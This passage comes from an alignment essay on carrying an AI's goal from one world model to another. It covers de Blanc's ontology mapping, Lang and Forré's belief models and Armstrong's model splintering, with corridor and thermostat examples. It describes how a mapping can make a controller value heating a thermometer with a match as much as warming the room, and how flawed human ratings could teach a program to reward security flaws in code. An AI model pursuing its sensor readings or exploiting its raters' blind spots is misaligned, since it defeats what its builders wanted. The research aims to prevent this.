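The best φ maps the cold room with the hot thermometer entirely to Warm, because this fits both the action and the reading perfectly. That state gets a utility of 1, so the controller values lighting a match as much as heating the room. De Blanc wanted to avoid goals about sensor readings, but here his method produces one. It behaves like the second reporter, reproducing the state the old model would have inferred from the evidence.

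The builders wanted a warm room, though one can defend the method by saying that the old model was wrong about matches and that φ faithfully preserves its concept of Warm. Improving the fit between the models can't show what the builders wanted, because φ already fits perfectly.

### Using what people believe

Lang and Forré address the same danger by modelling the person's mistakes. Their paper mentions an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes they rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a program modelled their mistaken belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could credit the reward to grasping and not to what the hand did.

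In their framework, a person values certain features of an agent's behaviour. The *ontology* λ gives the true strength of each feature in a course of events ξ, and the belief function ε gives the strengths the person believes in after seeing an observation o. If R is the value of each feature, then

true value of ξ = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) R(ω)

rating of o = Σ ε(o)(ω) R(ω)

where both sums run over the features ω. A *belief model* consists of the features, λ, ε and a set of allowed values for R. It is *complete* if the ratings leave no doubt about the true value of any course of events.

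Nobody can write down a person's real belief model, so the program uses a substitute, whose parts carry a hat. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear map Ψ from the substitute's features to the person's that satisfies

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ)

for every course of events. It is *belief-compatible* if Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every observation as well.

A *morphism* carries feature values the other way, from the person's model to the substitute. It is a linear map Φ that sends allowed values to allowed values and leaves all the true values and ratings unchanged. Lang and Forré prove that a morphism exists exactly when the substitute *covers* the person's model, meaning it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the person's model can. A belief-compatible translation guarantees that the substitute covers the person's model. If the substitute is also complete, any feature values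 that reproduce the person's ratings give the correct value for every course of events.

The arithmetic is the same as de Blanc's. The morphism can be the transpose of Ψ, and the transpose of φ is the matrix that turns old utilities into new ones. But the entries of Ψ need not be probabilities, so a new feature can be worth more than any old one. More importantly, Ψ has to exist, but the program never has to find it, because it learns the new values from ratings.

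### The corridor with ratings

Suppose the charging point is in new square 4 and is worth 1 for each step the agent spends there. A person who knows that the corridor has five squares rates short clips that show only the sensor readings. The features are the number of steps the agent spends on each square. When the sensor shows neither end, she thinks squares 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely.

| Clip | Steps she believes in, squares 1 to 5 | Her rating |
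|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| In between | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | ⅓ |
| Right end, then one step left | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Left end, then one step right | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first three clips show only that the values of squares 2, 3 and 4 add up to 1, so the charging point could be in any of them. The fourth clip gives square 4 a value of 1 and the fifth gives square 2 a value of 0, so square 3 must also have a value of 0. The ratings therefore place the charging point in square 4, which could not be determined from the two models alone.

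This works only if the program is right about her beliefs. Suppose she still thinks the corridor has four squares, with the charging point in the third. She would now rate the "in between" clip at ½, because she thinks it shows one of two squares, and would not change her other ratings. A program that assumed she knew about all five squares would infer that the squares' values were 0, 0, ½, 1 and 0, the same utilities that the symmetric version of de Blanc's mapping gave.

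Mistakes can have worse effects. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates computer code and fails to notice a security flaw in one sample. If no other sample makes her think of such flaws, her ratings contain no information about how bad these flaws are, and a program could learn to reward them.

For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the substitute's features from inside a large AI model. They rely on evidence that linear maps can turn such a model's internal activity into concepts people recognise. They need a version of the model that makes the same mistakes as the person. To get one, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. Their theory assumes an exact translation, and they leave an approximate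 version for later work. De Blanc's φ was already approximate, but his method doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting goal.

### When several translations are reasonable

Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when someone moves from one imperfect model to another and the old concepts stop applying cleanly. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places such cases on a continuum. They range from questions with one obvious answer, such as whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, to changes of ontology, where in extreme cases "it's really not clear what to do".

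His generalised models contain features, possible worlds and probabilities, and a relation links the worlds of one model to those of another. One natural requirement is that no set of worlds should be more probable than the set related to it. Suppose the old model gives Warm a probability of 0.9, and the new one gives Warm-1 and Warm-2 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Relating Warm to both satisfies the requirement, because their probabilities add up to 0.9. Relating Warm to the north wing would fail if that wing held only half the rooms.

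If half the rooms were warm and half were in the north wing, the wrong relation would pass, because these probabilities describe a single moment. De Blanc's score uses the dynamics, and the relation could too if each possible world were a whole history. In slides hosted by the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation, Armstrong lists weaknesses of his formalism, including that it does not integrate features well and that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand". These two weaknesses concern the parts of the formalism most relevant to carrying a goal from one model to another.

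*Reward splintering for AI design* covers the goal itself in more detail. The AI system creates and updates its own features, and people assign only one of them, the reward. When the reward's old definition no longer settles a case, the system extends it using people's meta-preferences, such as consistency, conservatism and simplicity. If several extensions remain reasonable, it uses a conservative mix of them. The system should check its choices with people at first, and continue alone once they can no longer guide it.

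Unlike φ's average, a conservative mix can lead the agent to divide its time between possible goals. In the corridor, the charging point could be in new square 3 or new square 4. With the printed φ, these squares have utilities of 0.496 and 1, so the agent stays in square 4 and never visits square 3. Suppose the agent instead scores each possible goal by the square root of the share of time it spends in that square, and adds the two scores. Staying in one square scores 1, while dividing its time equally scores about 1.41. The agent would therefore visit both squares and reach the charging point whichever square it was in.

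Such an agent needs a way to notice that its goal has become ambiguous. Checking which states φ divides between old states would catch the corridor's middle square but miss the cold room with the hot thermometer, because φ matches that room to Warm with certainty.
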